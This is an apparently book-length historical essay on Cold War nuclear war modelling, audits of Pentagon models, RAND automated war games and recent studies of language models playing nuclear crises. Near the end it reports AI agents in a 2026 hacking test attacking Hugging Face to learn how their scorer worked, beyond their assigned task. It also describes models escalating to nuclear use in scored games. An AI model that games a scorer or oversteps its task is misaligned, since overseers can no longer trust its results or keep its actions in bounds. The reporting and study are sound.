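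*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²).

Here *R* is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the silo. CEP stands for circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land. *P* is therefore 50 percent when *R* equals the CEP, and it rises to about 94 percent when *R* is twice the CEP.

Herbert York, a physicist who had been head of research at the Pentagon, gave figures for an American warhead when he testified to the Senate. York (1970), in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations*, put the chance of destroying a typical silo at 95 percent for a 200-kiloton warhead with a CEP of about 1/8 of a nautical mile. The lethal radius follows from those figures:

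1. A 95 percent chance of destruction leaves a 5 percent chance of survival, so 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²) = 0.05.
2. This requires (*R*/CEP)² to be about 4.32, so *R* is about 2.08 times the CEP.
3. With a CEP of 1/8 of a mile, *R* is about 0.26 miles.

The actual accuracy of American missiles was secret, but York noted that people in the previous year's debates had commonly used 1/4 of a mile. With a CEP of 1/4 mile, *R* is still 0.26 miles because the explosion is just as large, but (*R*/CEP)² falls to about 1.08 and *P* to about 53 percent. If an attacker fires one warhead at each of 1,000 silos, about 50 silos survive when *P* is 95 percent and about 470 when it is 53 percent. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so at 1/4 mile the warhead would need eight times the yield, or 1.6 megatons, to get back to 95 percent.

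A planner who had chosen the wrong missile accuracy would not discover the error from Monte Carlo runs. At 1/8 of a mile, the number of surviving silos would vary by chance between about 30 and 70 in nearly every run. At 1/4 of a mile, the range would be roughly 420 to 520. A planner who ran the 1/8-mile case thousands of times would see a narrow and reassuring spread of results, all far below the 470 or so silos likely to survive at 1/4 of a mile.

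### Who used the calculations

McNamara made it routine for the Pentagon to compare the costs and benefits of military programmes. He did this through the Planning Programming Budgeting System, which he used to take control of the armed services' budgets. According to *We Defend Every Place*, the system was well suited to computers, which could produce simulations and cost-benefit figures in great quantities. President Johnson was impressed, and in 1965 he ordered every federal agency to adopt it.

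Estimates of silo losses were also part of the debate over Safeguard, a system of interceptors meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The Soviet Union was testing a payload for its SS-9 missile that reportedly held three warheads of five megatons each. York recalled that in 1969 defence officials estimated the missile's accuracy, reliability and future numbers, and concluded that the United States had to deploy Safeguard to protect its Minuteman missiles. Predicted silo losses depended heavily on the missile's accuracy. For a silo of the same strength, the formula gives a five-megaton warhead a 33 percent chance of destroying it at a CEP of one mile, 80 percent at half a mile and more than 99 percent at a quarter of a mile.

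York pointed out that Soviet planners could make the same calculation for American missiles. Missile accuracy relative to range had improved about 400-fold since the German V-2 of 1944, and a cautious Soviet planner would have to expect it to improve by another factor of two or four. If he assumed an accuracy of 1/8 of a mile for American warheads, he would find that one shot at each Soviet silo would destroy nearly all of them.

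## What critics and auditors found wrong with the models

York's silo calculation used only a few numbers, so a reader who doubted one could replace it. Few models of war were so easy to check. In *Models, Simulations, and Games*, Shubik and Brewer (1972) counted about 450 models, simulations and games in active use at the Defense Department. More than a quarter of those they surveyed contained over 10,000 computer instructions, and outside experts had reviewed only about half.

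In the early 1960s, the critics were mostly scientists and social scientists who objected to how strategists calculated nuclear war, whether or not they used a computer. The surveyors and auditors of the 1970s accepted that the Pentagon would go on calculating, but they objected to large programs that nobody outside the office running them could check.

### Numbers without experience behind them

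P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist, had directed operational research for the Royal Navy during the Second World War. The field relied on records of real operations. Analysts at the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, for example, noticed that aircrews were setting depth charges to explode well below the surface, although many U-boats were still close to the surface when the charges fell. Crews switched to a shallower setting and began to sink more submarines. The analysts soon saw from new attack reports that they had been right.

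In a 1961 article in *Encounter*, Blackett objected that the analysts of nuclear war had no such records. Solly Zuckerman, the chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, similarly argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1962 that analysis could not replace a commander's judgement, because nobody could put numbers on many of the things that decide a war.

This objection applies as much to calculations on paper as to those on a computer, and it also applies to the intuition of generals. Herman Kahn, a physicist who had made his name at RAND with *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), used to ask officers who criticised his methods how many thermonuclear wars they had fought recently. None had fought any, so they could not claim that experience made their intuition more reliable than his arithmetic.

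But Kahn's question does not make the arithmetic right. Some of the inputs were based on evidence from warhead and missile tests. Nobody had evidence about how a government would behave after losing ten cities, or whether its orders would still reach anyone, so a calculation that combined both kinds of input was only as reliable as the guesses in it.

E. S. Quade, a RAND mathematician who edited *Analysis for Military Decisions* (1964), defended models because they make assumptions explicit, while a planner who relies on intuition keeps his in his head. This is a good defence of any model whose assumptions other people can see.

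### Game theory and invented payoffs

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician at the University of Michigan who studied game theory, accepted its mathematics but objected in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) to how strategists used it. To calculate the best choice in a crisis, a strategist needs a value for each outcome and often a probability for what the enemy will do. Rapoport argued that for nuclear war, strategists made up both. A probability usually summarises how often something has happened in many similar cases, and there had been no such series of nuclear crises.

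An example with invented figures shows how much the answer depends on the figures chosen. Two countries must each decide whether to wait or strike first. The numbers are the percentage of its own cities that each country loses.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A loses 0, B loses 0 | A loses 90, B loses 40 |
| **A strikes** | A loses 40, B loses 90 | A loses 80, B loses 80 |

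If A expects B to wait, A should wait too. Let *q* be the chance that B will strike. On average, A loses 90*q* percent of its cities if it waits, and 40(1 − *q*) + 80*q*, or 40 + 40*q*, percent if it strikes. A therefore loses fewer cities by striking only when *q* is above 80 percent. Now suppose an analyst thinks A would lose 10 percent of its cities after a successful first strike, not 40. A's average loss from striking is then 10 + 70*q* percent, and striking becomes the better choice when *q* is above 50 percent. Changing this one guess makes A much readier to start a war, and A still has no way to measure *q*.

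A second mistake is to treat the conflict as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side loses the other side gains. An analyst can make this game zero-sum by scoring each outcome for A as B's losses minus A's losses:

| A's score | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0 | −50 |
| **A strikes** | 50 | 0 |

A now does better by striking whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both strike and each loses 80 percent of its cities. The analyst has used the same losses as before, but by subtracting them he has given peace and mutual destruction the same score, zero. (Wiener's warning about a victory on points concerned a similar kind of score.)

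Shubik, a Yale economist and game theorist, accepted part of this criticism. He and Brewer wrote that zero-sum games often represent combat badly beyond a simple tactical encounter, because the two sides' interests may not be wholly opposed. They added that analysts might leave out human factors that could be crucial, to keep the mathematics manageable.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent time at RAND, had already given the best reply in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The book deals largely with conflicts in which the two sides also share an interest, such as avoiding a war that would ruin both. Game theory could therefore describe the first table, and an analyst who used the second had chosen the wrong game. Someone still has to make up the payoffs, though, and Schelling's answer does not help with that.

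Game theory was also a small part of what the Pentagon paid for, so critics who concentrated on it missed most of the modeling work. Shubik and Brewer estimated that game-theory studies of conflict received $1 million to $2 million a year at most, while building military models, simulations and games cost $30 million to $40 million.

Two other books made a broader charge. In *The War Game* (1963), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz attacked what he called the new civilian militarists. In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political scientist Philip Green argued that deterrence theorists presented political and moral choices as if they were technical findings. A 1965 review of Kahn's *On Escalation* in The New York Review of Books made a similar complaint, that his first book had joined "dubious political judgments with computerized strategic options." *On Escalation* arranges conflict as a ladder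 of 44 steps, from ordinary diplomatic unpleasantness to all-out nuclear war. The reviewer feared that such a ladder would make nuclear war seem normal and therefore more likely, since for most people the only guarantee against it was that they could not imagine it.

Kahn answered that governments were going to escalate anyway and had better know something of the risks. The reviewer thought this answer "not such a bad one". Kahn also warned that relying even on slow, step-by-step escalation was dangerous. Neither man had evidence about whether reading such a book makes an official bolder or more careful. The charge of disguised politics is easier to test, because a reader can look for a study's political assumptions and check whether its author admitted them.

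### Models that nobody had checked

Quade's defence of models depends on other people being able to see what is in them. Shubik and Brewer investigated whether this was true at the Pentagon, working with GAO, which the House Appropriations Committee had asked to look into military gaming. In 1971 they sent a 70-page questionnaire to the people who best knew 135 of the models and received 132 usable replies. The sample leaned towards the Army and included several of the larger or more heavily used models, so its percentages may not hold for all 450 models.

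| Question | Replies for the 132 models |
|---|---|
| Has an outside professional reviewed it? | Yes for 65, no for 53, no answer for 14 |
| Has anyone tested its sensitivity to changed inputs? | No for 45 percent |
| Did anyone check the input data? | Thoroughly for 14 percent, not at all for 16 percent, unknown or no answer for 13 percent, partly for the rest |
| Could another site run it? | Generally yes for 24 |
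| How many briefings used its results? | None for 15, at least one for 61, unknown for 56 |
| What did it cost in total? | No figure for 25 |

In a sensitivity test, an analyst changes one input at a time, runs the model again and sees how much the result changes, as it did when York's missile accuracy went from 1/8 of a mile to 1/4. Without such a test, users of a large model do not know which of its hundreds of inputs matter. The most common way to get the inputs was to accept them from another military agency without further checks.

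Secrecy explains little of this. Some 72 percent of the models were unclassified as long as nobody attached the real data, so outsiders could have examined those programs. But 57 percent of the respondents thought an external review board would do harm, and only one thought it would be highly useful. They doubted that anyone could assemble a panel good enough to review a model in depth, and many felt they could do all the necessary reviewing themselves. Shubik and Brewer doubted that the respondents could. A colleague had suggested to them, half jokingly, that a model in this business counted as validated if the customer was happy.

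Most of the models evaluated weapons, military doctrine or the make-up of forces, often for the service that wanted them. Shubik and Brewer thought model-builders too often acted as advocates. Builders who did not question the conditions their customer set could support practically any point of view by choosing suitable guesses. Only one model in the sample had a mainly political or diplomatic purpose. This had hardly changed by 1975, when the Pentagon's *Catalog of Wargaming and Military Simulation Models* listed 152 models and simulations, two of them politico-military.

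Large models worried Shubik and Brewer most. When the people who had built one moved to other jobs, their successors often did not know what it was supposed to do or how it worked, but might use it anyway because it had cost so much. Political games like the SIGMA series seldom cost more than $10,000 apart from the players' time, and they attracted cabinet officials and senior generals. Most of the money went to computer models that junior officers and contractors built and senior people rarely examined.

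Some of the survey's conclusions go further than its figures. Respondents reported that only 15 models had led to no briefings and did not know whether another 56 had led to any, but Shubik and Brewer wrote that half the models had not led to a single briefing. Half of the models from 1971–72 had gone without outside review, compared with 23 percent of those from 1966–67. Shubik and Brewer concluded that outside review was declining, but the newer models had had less time to be reviewed. It is still striking how little the respondents knew about the models, because the Pentagon had chosen them as the people best informed.

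Both authors wanted to keep using models. They proposed creating a permanent review board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, keeping proper records for every model, and shifting money from new models to basic research. They also wanted Congress to have its own experts to challenge the Pentagon's studies, and they cited the Safeguard debate as an example. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, supported Safeguard, and George Rathjens of MIT opposed it. Rathjens had estimated that about a quarter of the Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack, while Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 percent. Because both men had used explicit calculations instead of relying on intuition, other specialists could trace the gap to particular assumptions, such as how much blast a silo could withstand.

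In its own report on the survey, GAO concluded that many of the models needed improvement, including in the quality and availability of their data. Brewer and Shubik later expanded their criticism in their book *The War Game* (1979).

### Where the numbers came from

The survey showed that few people checked their data thoroughly. In *Models, Data, and War*, a RAND study for the Air Force, Stockfisch (1975) examined the data used in models of conventional war. He concentrated on firepower scores, which many models used to compare armies. An analyst gives each type of weapon a score, multiplies it by the number of weapons of that type and adds up the results. The ratio of the two armies' totals then serves as a measure of relative strength.

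Suppose that Blue has 100 tanks and 40 howitzers, and Red has 60 tanks and 100 howitzers. If a tank scores 10 and a howitzer 5, Blue leads by 1,200 to 1,100. If a howitzer also scores 10, Red leads by 1,600 to 1,400. Which side is stronger depends on what a howitzer is worth compared with a tank, and Stockfisch thought that nobody knew enough about war to say. He concluded that better data would not fix the method, because the scores would still be arbitrary.

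The scores for single weapons were also doubtful. For a shell, one ingredient was the lethal area, which combines the chance of disabling a soldier at each point around the explosion:

*A* = ∫∫ *P*(*x*, *y*) d*x* d*y*.

Here *P*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that the shell disables a soldier standing at that point. Suppose a shell has a 50 percent chance of disabling anyone within an area of 1,000 square metres and a 10 percent chance in the 3,000 square metres around that. Its lethal area is 500 + 300 = 800 square metres. If there is one soldier for every 100 square metres, a model will calculate eight casualties per shell. If the soldiers lie down or dig in, the same shell might actually disable only two.

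A laboratory may have measured a shell's fragments carefully, but for a different purpose, such as comparing two designs. The result then passes through several offices before it reaches a model of a whole campaign, and each office may add its own judgements. Stockfisch found that one organisation could treat the untested output of another's model as fact and feed it into its own model. He advised anyone who came across such a number to ask whether it came from a measurement or a model, whether anyone had tested that model, and whose judgement had filled the gaps.

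He proposed moving a large share of the talent from building models to running field trials, in which soldiers would use real weapons under controlled conditions while instruments recorded the results. Like Shubik and Brewer, he thought quantitative methods could help greatly. He did not put all the blame on the analysts, since the officials who asked for the studies had largely created the pressures behind them.

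### Questions with no correct formula

GAO's *Models, Data, And War* (1980) reaches conclusions similar to Stockfisch's from a wider range of sources. The auditors reviewed more than 900 technical reports and articles dating back to the Second World War and interviewed officials and analysts. The Defense Department estimated that it spent about a quarter of a billion dollars a year on quantitative studies.

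GAO distinguished between problems with a well-understood mathematical form, as many in engineering have, and those it called "squishy", a term it borrowed from the analyst Ralph Strauch. One of its examples was what forces NATO needed for its defence, which depends partly on how stubbornly soldiers will fight. Two analysts with the same knowledge can write different, equally plausible equations for such a problem and reach very different conclusions, and nobody can prove either wrong, even though the computer prints a precise answer for each. GAO thought officials who treated such models as an extension of science were making a serious mistake.

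Lanchester's equations show how hard it was to test such a theory. In 1954 the analyst J. H. Engel compared them with the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945, and his curve closely matched the daily number of surviving Americans. But he had calculated the loss rates from the same battle, so the match did not show that anyone could have used the equations to predict the result. He also had no daily count of Japanese losses, so he could not check the half of the theory that described them.

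GAO did not doubt that quantitative methods had helped defence decisions, and it blamed their failings more on institutions than on technology. It recommended that the Secretary of Defense reassess how the department managed its models, and that the Joint Chiefs review the evidence for how studies represented combat. It also urged Congress to insist on knowing a study's assumptions and how thoroughly its model had been evaluated. The department replied that its existing arrangements were satisfactory.

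Later work suggests that they were not. GAO's *DOD Simulations*, a report on three Army simulations, recommended that the Secretary of Defense consider requiring a statement about validation with every set of results. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. Davis and Blumenthal, writing for RAND, complained that the Defense Department was more interested in linking its models together than in whether they were valid, and that many of them rested on "a base of sand".

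*Six Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* answers these criticisms by listing legitimate uses for models that are unproven or even partly wrong. The analyst must be clear about the purpose. For instance, he can deliberately choose assumptions that count against his own case. If York's formula still leaves enough missiles to retaliate under the plausible accuracy figure that is worst for the American defenders, the force is probably safe from that kind of attack, even though nobody knows the true accuracy. The same model would be a poor guide to exactly how many missiles would survive.

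Stockfisch and GAO's 1980 auditors wrote about conventional war, which analysts could at least study through old battles and field trials. Their findings do not directly show that any nuclear model was wrong, but a planner modelling a whole nuclear war had the same difficulty with human behaviour and no past nuclear war to study.

### Measuring progress in Vietnam

The Vietnam War gave critics an example of officials measuring a real war as it happened. The war had no front line to follow on a map, so McNamara's Pentagon and the American command in Saigon tracked figures such as enemy dead, bombing sorties and the number of villages under government control.

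The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was one of the most elaborate schemes. Each month, American district advisers graded the hamlets in their areas from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development. Hamlets that the Viet Cong controlled had a separate category. Computers combined the grades for more than 12,000 hamlets. At the end of 1967, the system showed about two-thirds of South Vietnam's population living in relatively secure places. A few weeks later, the Viet Cong and North Vietnamese attacked cities and towns across the country in the Tet Offensive.

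The advisers could not visit every hamlet each month, and they were partly grading their own work. Commanders were more tempted to inflate the body count, because their superiors judged them by it. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam, more than half of those who replied said that units had often inflated the count. Officers had adopted it as a sign of progress, but it had become a goal in itself. Computers let headquarters collect such figures faster and in greater detail, but an army with paper forms could have made the same mistake.

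Harry Summers, an Army colonel, began his book *On Strategy* (1982) with a popular story that blames the computer itself. He presented it as a bitter story that had gone round late in the Vietnam War, not as the record of a real calculation. In the story, officials of the new Nixon administration in 1969 fed a Pentagon computer everything they knew about the United States and North Vietnam, including population, industrial output and numbers of tanks and aircraft. They asked when the United States would win, and the answer was that it had won in 1964.

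Analysts also used the numbers to argue against the strategy of attrition. McNamara's own Systems Analysis office studied reports of firefights and found that the enemy had started most of them. If the enemy could choose when to fight, he could also limit his losses to what he could replace, and the United States could not win by killing soldiers faster than North Vietnam sent them. The office had reached this conclusion by 1967, from the same kind of statistics that the command in Saigon was using to report progress.

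## What happened when machines played the war games

Wiener warned about a machine that chose the moves in a war, but most Pentagon models only calculated the results of moves people had chosen. In the early 1980s, RAND built programs that could replace the human teams. More recently, researchers have had language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, play national leaders. In one set of simulated crises from 2026, the experimenter counted nuclear use in 20 of 21 games, but his rules rewarded whichever side escalated further.

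### RAND's automated players

In 1979 the Defense Department asked for new ways to study nuclear strategy. *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) reports that the department had found its own analysis too often shallow, partly because the methods were too simple. A war game with human teams could place a nuclear strike within a larger war, but it was slow, covered only one scenario, and could not be repeated exactly. In April 1980 RAND began work on a system that replaced some or all of the teams with programs. An analyst could then run the same war many times, changing one assumption at a time.

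Red Agent stood for the Soviet Union and Blue Agent for the United States. Scenario Agent decided what other countries did, such as whether they offered bases or joined the fighting, and Force Agent tracked the forces and computed the results of combat. Red and Blue followed heuristics, rules of thumb that work most of the time but usually do not find the best possible move. They chose among war plans that military specialists had written, with branches for what the enemy might do. Before choosing, an agent could run a smaller game inside the main one to project how the other side would respond.

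RAND deliberately allowed these projections to be wrong. Analysts could choose among several versions of the Soviet Union (Ivan 1, Ivan 2 and so on) and the United States (Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on), and Red's model of Blue did not have to match the Blue it was playing against.

In an invented example, a Soviet offensive has stalled, and Red Agent must either halt or fire a few nuclear weapons at American air bases. Its internal game models Blue, the American side, as Sam 1, which gives up after a small nuclear attack. The game predicts a quick victory, so Red fires. But the analyst has set Blue to behave as Sam 2, which replies in kind, and the war spreads. If the analyst reruns the game and gives Red the correct model of Blue, Red halts.

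The analyst's choice of which Ivan and which Sam to use therefore strongly affected how readily the automated players used nuclear weapons. RAND's first experiments followed a war from a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, through fighting in Europe, to an intercontinental nuclear exchange. This escalation is weak evidence of the programs' own tendencies, because nuclear forces were the project's main subject and the researchers wanted to study every stage.

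Unlike Wiener's machine, these players did not learn and had no single score to maximise. Davis and Winnefeld wanted to judge a war as a commander might, by who controlled what and which options remained, instead of by counting surviving missiles. An agent that picks from a list of written plans can still pick a ruinous one, but it is unlikely to find a ruinous plan that nobody had thought of.

People could also inspect the rules, which answered one of the auditors' main complaints about military models. Davis and Winnefeld judged the method "both feasible and powerful", but they expected the results of so many runs to be hard to summarise. A year later, Bennett and Davis wrote in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (1984) that the prototype had raised "very challenging issues" about how to use people and machines together. Davis directed the centre, so both assessments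 came from inside the project.

### Language models as national leaders

Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage, then train it further to follow instructions. It can play a war game as a person would, by reading a description of the crisis and writing down a move. Unlike Red Agent, it has no list of rules that an analyst can read to see why it made that move.

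Two studies from 2024 set the pattern for later work. Kenneth Payne of King's College London summarises both in his own study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put several language models into simplified conflicts and found that they tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The models also failed to respond sensibly to differences between opponents. Jacquelyn Schneider, who has studied the SIGMA games, co-authored both 2024 papers.

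Payne thought that such studies relied too much on single decisions or simplified payoffs, which give players no time to build or lose a reputation. He therefore ran a longer game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two imaginary countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

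On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options adapted from Kahn's escalation ladder, which ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Once a model chose a nuclear-level move, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving it one to three steps higher by "accident", without telling the opponent that the extra escalation was unintended.

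| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached strategic nuclear threats or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game except one, which GPT-5.2 played against itself. That count may be slightly too high, since it includes every option that Payne ranked at or above a tactical strike, and two of those were threats to attack cities. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent backed down only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

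All-out nuclear war was much rarer, happening only three times. According to Payne's main text, only Gemini chose it deliberately, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule escalated a less severe choice. In some footnotes, however, he describes the same moves as GPT-5.2's own decision. In one of these games, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but made only a conventional attack. On turn 19, one turn before the deadline, it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into a full-scale attack.

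### What the rules rewarded

Payne's scoring makes the high rate of nuclear use less surprising. Each option had a hidden rating, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war. After every turn, the side with the higher-rated action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two ratings. A side with a large enough lead won outright. If neither side did so in a game with a deadline, the side with more territory at the end won. Nuclear fighting destroyed military forces, which weakened a side in later turns, but civilian deaths and ruined cities did not reduce either side's territory.

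Payne intended a second rule to make a strategic threat count in full only after someone had shown a willingness to use nuclear weapons, but it also gave players a reason to be the first to use one. Suppose one side launches a full conventional assault, rated 80, and the other threatens to destroy its cities, rated 850. If nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon, the program counts the threat as only 350, so the gap is 270. Once either side has made a tactical nuclear strike, the threat counts in full, the gap becomes 770, and the side making the threat gains almost three times as much territory.

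This is close to the war game that Wiener feared, in which a player can win on points even as it loses its cities. But the models were not simply maximising the score. They were given the outcome of each turn but not the ratings, and they had not practised the game repeatedly, as Samuel's program practised checkers. GPT-5.2 lost all four of the games it played against other models without a deadline, because it held back while the opponent took territory. A program designed only to gain territory would have escalated much sooner.

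Payne suspects that this restraint came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards those they prefer. The raters may have favoured peaceful answers, but Payne could not confirm his explanation without access to OpenAI's training records. If he is right, the training made GPT-5.2 slow to escalate but did not prevent escalation. The model reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only about one in six games without a deadline, but in every game with one.

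The models may also have been imitating strategists. Their training text included a great deal of Cold War writing about nuclear weapons, some of which treats tactical weapons as usable. Payne then assigned them two countries from that period and gave them prompts that mentioned "escalation control". He replies that the same profiles produced very different play. In one scenario about the loyalty of allies, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. This difference shows that the setting did not determine the moves, but not which moves came from imitation and which from the scoring. Replaying the same crises with a score that counted the dead on both sides would help to separate the two.

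### How much depends on the prompt

The deadline results have a similar weakness. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the games without them, so Payne never tested the same crisis both ways. Some of the deadline prompts also came close to instructing the players to attack. In the first-strike scenario, players were told that hesitation meant annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the enemy was trying to overthrow the government, and players were told that "all options must be considered". All three all-out wars happened in these two scenarios. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

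*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models play Alpha, a country competing with Beta for an imaginary resource called oranium. Each model receives the same history of nine rounds and then chooses a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Only the language of the prompt changes, so any difference in the tenth round must come from the language.

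Several of the models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when the experimenters asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part once the experimenters presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in conversation is therefore a poor guide to how a model will act in a game. A launch in this game is also a poor guide to how a model would respond in conversation, because it may show only that the model understood the rules. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, Beta cannot retaliate, and a launch ends the contest in Alpha's favour, so launching is an easy way to win.

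Human players also know that a game is fictional, so pretend stakes alone do not make it worthless. The players in Bloomfield's Polish crisis avoided nuclear war although no real city was at risk, but they had some idea of what such a war would mean and were not scored on territory. Payne had no human players, so he compared his results with history, in which no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. He suggested that models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962, or that leaders may never have faced enough pressure to break the taboo. People playing his game under the same rules would be a better comparison than real governments, for which a mistake would have been far worse.

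Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but that armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support. He worries that a model that gives cautious advice in one crisis may give very different advice in another. His experiment supports that worry fairly well, since GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much between scenarios, but it can't be used to estimate how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers a wider range of situations, including arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

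### Agents that pursued the scorer

The clearest recent case of AI systems pursuing a score came from a civilian hacking test rather than a war game. In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills by having thousands of AI agents, models that can take actions on a computer, try to break into practice programs by a specified method. Many of the tasks were impossible by mistake. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked their work, more than by stealing answers. An AI classifier reviewed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and judged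 this the main motive for about 60, though METR did not check these labels in detail. Unlike Wiener's machine, these agents broke the rules of their task to find out how to get a passing mark, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside what they had been asked to do.

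## The shrinking time to decide

Wiener's second argument against handing a war to machines applied even to a machine with a perfect victory criterion. In his 1960 article, he wrote that people and machines work on different time scales. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism is useless. A driver has the same trouble when he sees a wall too late to stop the car.

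This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its owner. Wiener recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the right charm in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener's comparison with ataxia also applies here, because a working switch helps only someone who learns in time that he should use it. An American president had the switch, since the armed forces would carry out a nuclear strike on his order, but he might not learn in time whether to use it. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which reviewed the Pentagon's organisation, reported that perhaps "no President could be sure" an attack was in progress until he had confirmation that warheads had exploded. The National Security Archive's collection of declassified records on rapid launch (2019) includes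 the panel's remark and most of the figures needed to calculate how long a president would have had to decide.

### A budget of minutes

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This requires officers to detect the attack, assess it and confer, the president to decide, and crews to receive the order and carry it out. The longer the other steps take, the less time the president has to decide.

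| Minutes | Attack by land-based missiles | Attack by submarine missiles |
|---|---|---|
| From launch to first impact | 30 | 3.5 |
| Detection, with radar confirmation for land-based missiles | −15 | −0.5 |
| Assessment and conference | −4 | −4 |
| Sending the order and, for land-based missiles, getting them clear | −7 | −4 |
| Left for the president | 4 | −5 |

The four minutes for assessment and the half-minute for detecting a submarine's missile are assumptions. The first column uses 15 minutes because BMEWS could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before impact. The seven minutes come from a 1975 RAND report, which estimated that Minuteman missiles would take about that long to reach high altitude after the president's decision.

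Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA and the Pentagon, gave a similar figure in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, from the National Security Archive, quotes his statement that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In the first column, a conference of one to five minutes leaves the president within that range.

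The president would have had much longer to decide if nobody waited for the radars. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile, which would have left him 14 to 19 minutes after a four-minute conference. Around 1970 a naval officer told a government advisory committee that there were "about 20 minutes in there" when the president might decide. The president would have that long only if he acted on the satellites alone and hardly anyone conferred.

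The result also depends on how quickly the launch crews could act. Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas thought crews needed 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and execute an order, on top of four minutes to transmit it. If those steps took 15 minutes, the president would have had to decide before the radars detected anything. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, says the crews needed three minutes at most and that the 11-minute figure was out of date by then.

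Soviet submarine missiles posed a different danger. In the mid-1970s they were not accurate enough to destroy silos, but they could reach Washington and the command posts before an order got out. Pentagon officials studied this case in 1981, assuming that American forces were already on high alert. They found that attacks on the command system would begin 3.5 minutes after the first missile broke the surface, and that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, reach a decision and send the order in that time. In the table's submarine column, time runs out during the conference, before anyone consults the president.

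McNamara had been more optimistic in 1961. He told Senator John Stennis that 15 minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles.

A president faces these deadlines only if he wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are hit. If he is willing to lose many of them, he can wait for the explosions and retaliate with submarines and any surviving bombers, as long as someone with the authority to order it is alive and can reach the crews. Much of the argument over launch on warning was about whether preserving the use of the land-based missiles justified such a rushed decision.

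### York's Senate testimony

York thought they were not. He told a Senate subcommittee on 8 April 1970 that Safeguard would disappoint its supporters once it was in service, and that the Pentagon would then look for another way to protect its missiles. Launch on warning, he said, would be "the surest, quickest and the cheapest". In his description, sensors detect that enemy missiles have left the ground, someone analyses the data to find out whether they threaten the American missiles, and if they do, the American missiles launch before the warheads arrive.

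Engineers designed Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, to take off within 15 minutes of an order because they expected 15 minutes' warning. A major reason for the switch to Titan II and Minuteman in the early 1960s was that their fuels allowed a faster launch.

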